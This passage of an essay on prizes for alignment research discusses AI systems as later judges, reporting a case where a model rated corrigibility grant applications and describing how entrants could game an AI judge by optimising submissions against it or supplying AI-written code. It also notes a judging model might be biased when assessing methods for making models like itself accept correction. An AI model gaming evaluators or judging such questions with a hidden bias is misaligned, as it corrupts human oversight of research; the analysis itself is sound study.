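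Prize money paid in 2037 may also be worth less to alignment researchers than these figures suggest. Some expect either a catastrophe, after which nobody could collect, or an economy so rich that a prize would hardly matter. They might still care about the honour.

The commenter thought everything would depend on picking the juries and getting them to say what they would count as things going well. Jurors who were famous or had published their views would be easier to predict. "Making things go well" is even vaguer than "solving alignment". To reward someone for preventing a disaster, a jury would have to be confident that the disaster would otherwise have happened, and later evidence does not always show this.

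### AI systems as later judges

Delaney also mentions that advanced AI may be able to help evaluate the work, which is another reason to wait. A grantmaker today has to rely on scarce experts, but a prize committee in 2030 might have a capable AI system read everything published on a question. The rolling prize would benefit greatly from cheap and reliable judges because it would need 100 jury decisions.

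There is little evidence so far on how well models judge conceptual work. Leike's team reported slow progress on fuzzy tasks. A more direct comparison comes from the Corrigibility Research Fund, though it covers grant proposals, not finished research. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, Harms describes rating each application as very promising, promising or not promising. A separate copy of Claude Opus 5 then rated 93 of them, using a draft of Harms's guidance.

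Claude and Harms gave the same rating 73% of the time. Harms points out that rejecting every application would have done slightly better, matching Harms's ratings about 75% of the time. On whether an application was at all promising, they agreed about 80% of the time, compared with about 63% expected by chance, so their agreement was a little under halfway between chance and perfect.

The percentages Harms gives imply that in 19 cases Harms and Claude disagreed about whether an applicant showed promise. After reading Claude's reasons, Harms adopted its view in 12 of them, which lowered Harms's rating of the applicant in 8 cases and raised it in 4. In 4 more cases, Harms added to the guidance, and a newer model, Claude Fable 5, then gave the same rating as Harms. Harms overruled Claude in the remaining 3.

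This shows that a model can lead a judge to reconsider. It is weaker evidence that the model was right, since Claude was applying Harms's standards and could see Harms's email replies to applicants, which sometimes hinted at an opinion. Nobody yet knows how good any of the projects will be. Harms read every application before consulting Claude, so the model saved no reading, and it took about 13 hours to run.

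The fund is also an early example of what happens when people write for the judge. Many applications resembled one another, and Harms thought that applicants' AI agents had added some of the references to Harms's own theory of corrigibility. Two applications from people with strong academic records read as though an AI had written them and cited the theory in a way that Harms found superficial. Claude kept rating both as promising even after Harms nudged it to be less charitable.

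Claude also tended to give credit when an applicant's technical claims matched their published code, and it sometimes downloaded a program to check how many tests it passed. Harms was not worried that applicants were lying about their code. But an AI agent can write a working program with hundreds of tests in an afternoon, so an applicant who knew that Claude would be judging could easily supply one, even if it had little to do with corrigibility.

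The problem is worse when entrants can run the judging model themselves. An entrant could have an AI write 100 versions of an essay, score them all with that model, and submit the best. Part of its score would come from luck, as with the best of many submissions to a public leaderboard. Adding more copies of the same model to the panel would remove the random variation, but not a consistent bias toward a certain style. The entrant could also discover that bias by experiment.

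An award judged in 2030 by the best AI system available then would be hard to game by practising on the judge, because that model does not exist yet. But researchers would also find it harder to guess how that system would judge their work, which would weaken the incentive. The system's training may also have biased it on the question it is judging, especially if it has to compare methods for making models like itself accept correction.

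Harms's ratings could provide a small test in a few years, if someone compared what became of the 8 applicants whom Claude persuaded Harms to mark down and the 4 it persuaded Harms to take more seriously. The comparison would be fair only if both groups had found the money to do the work.
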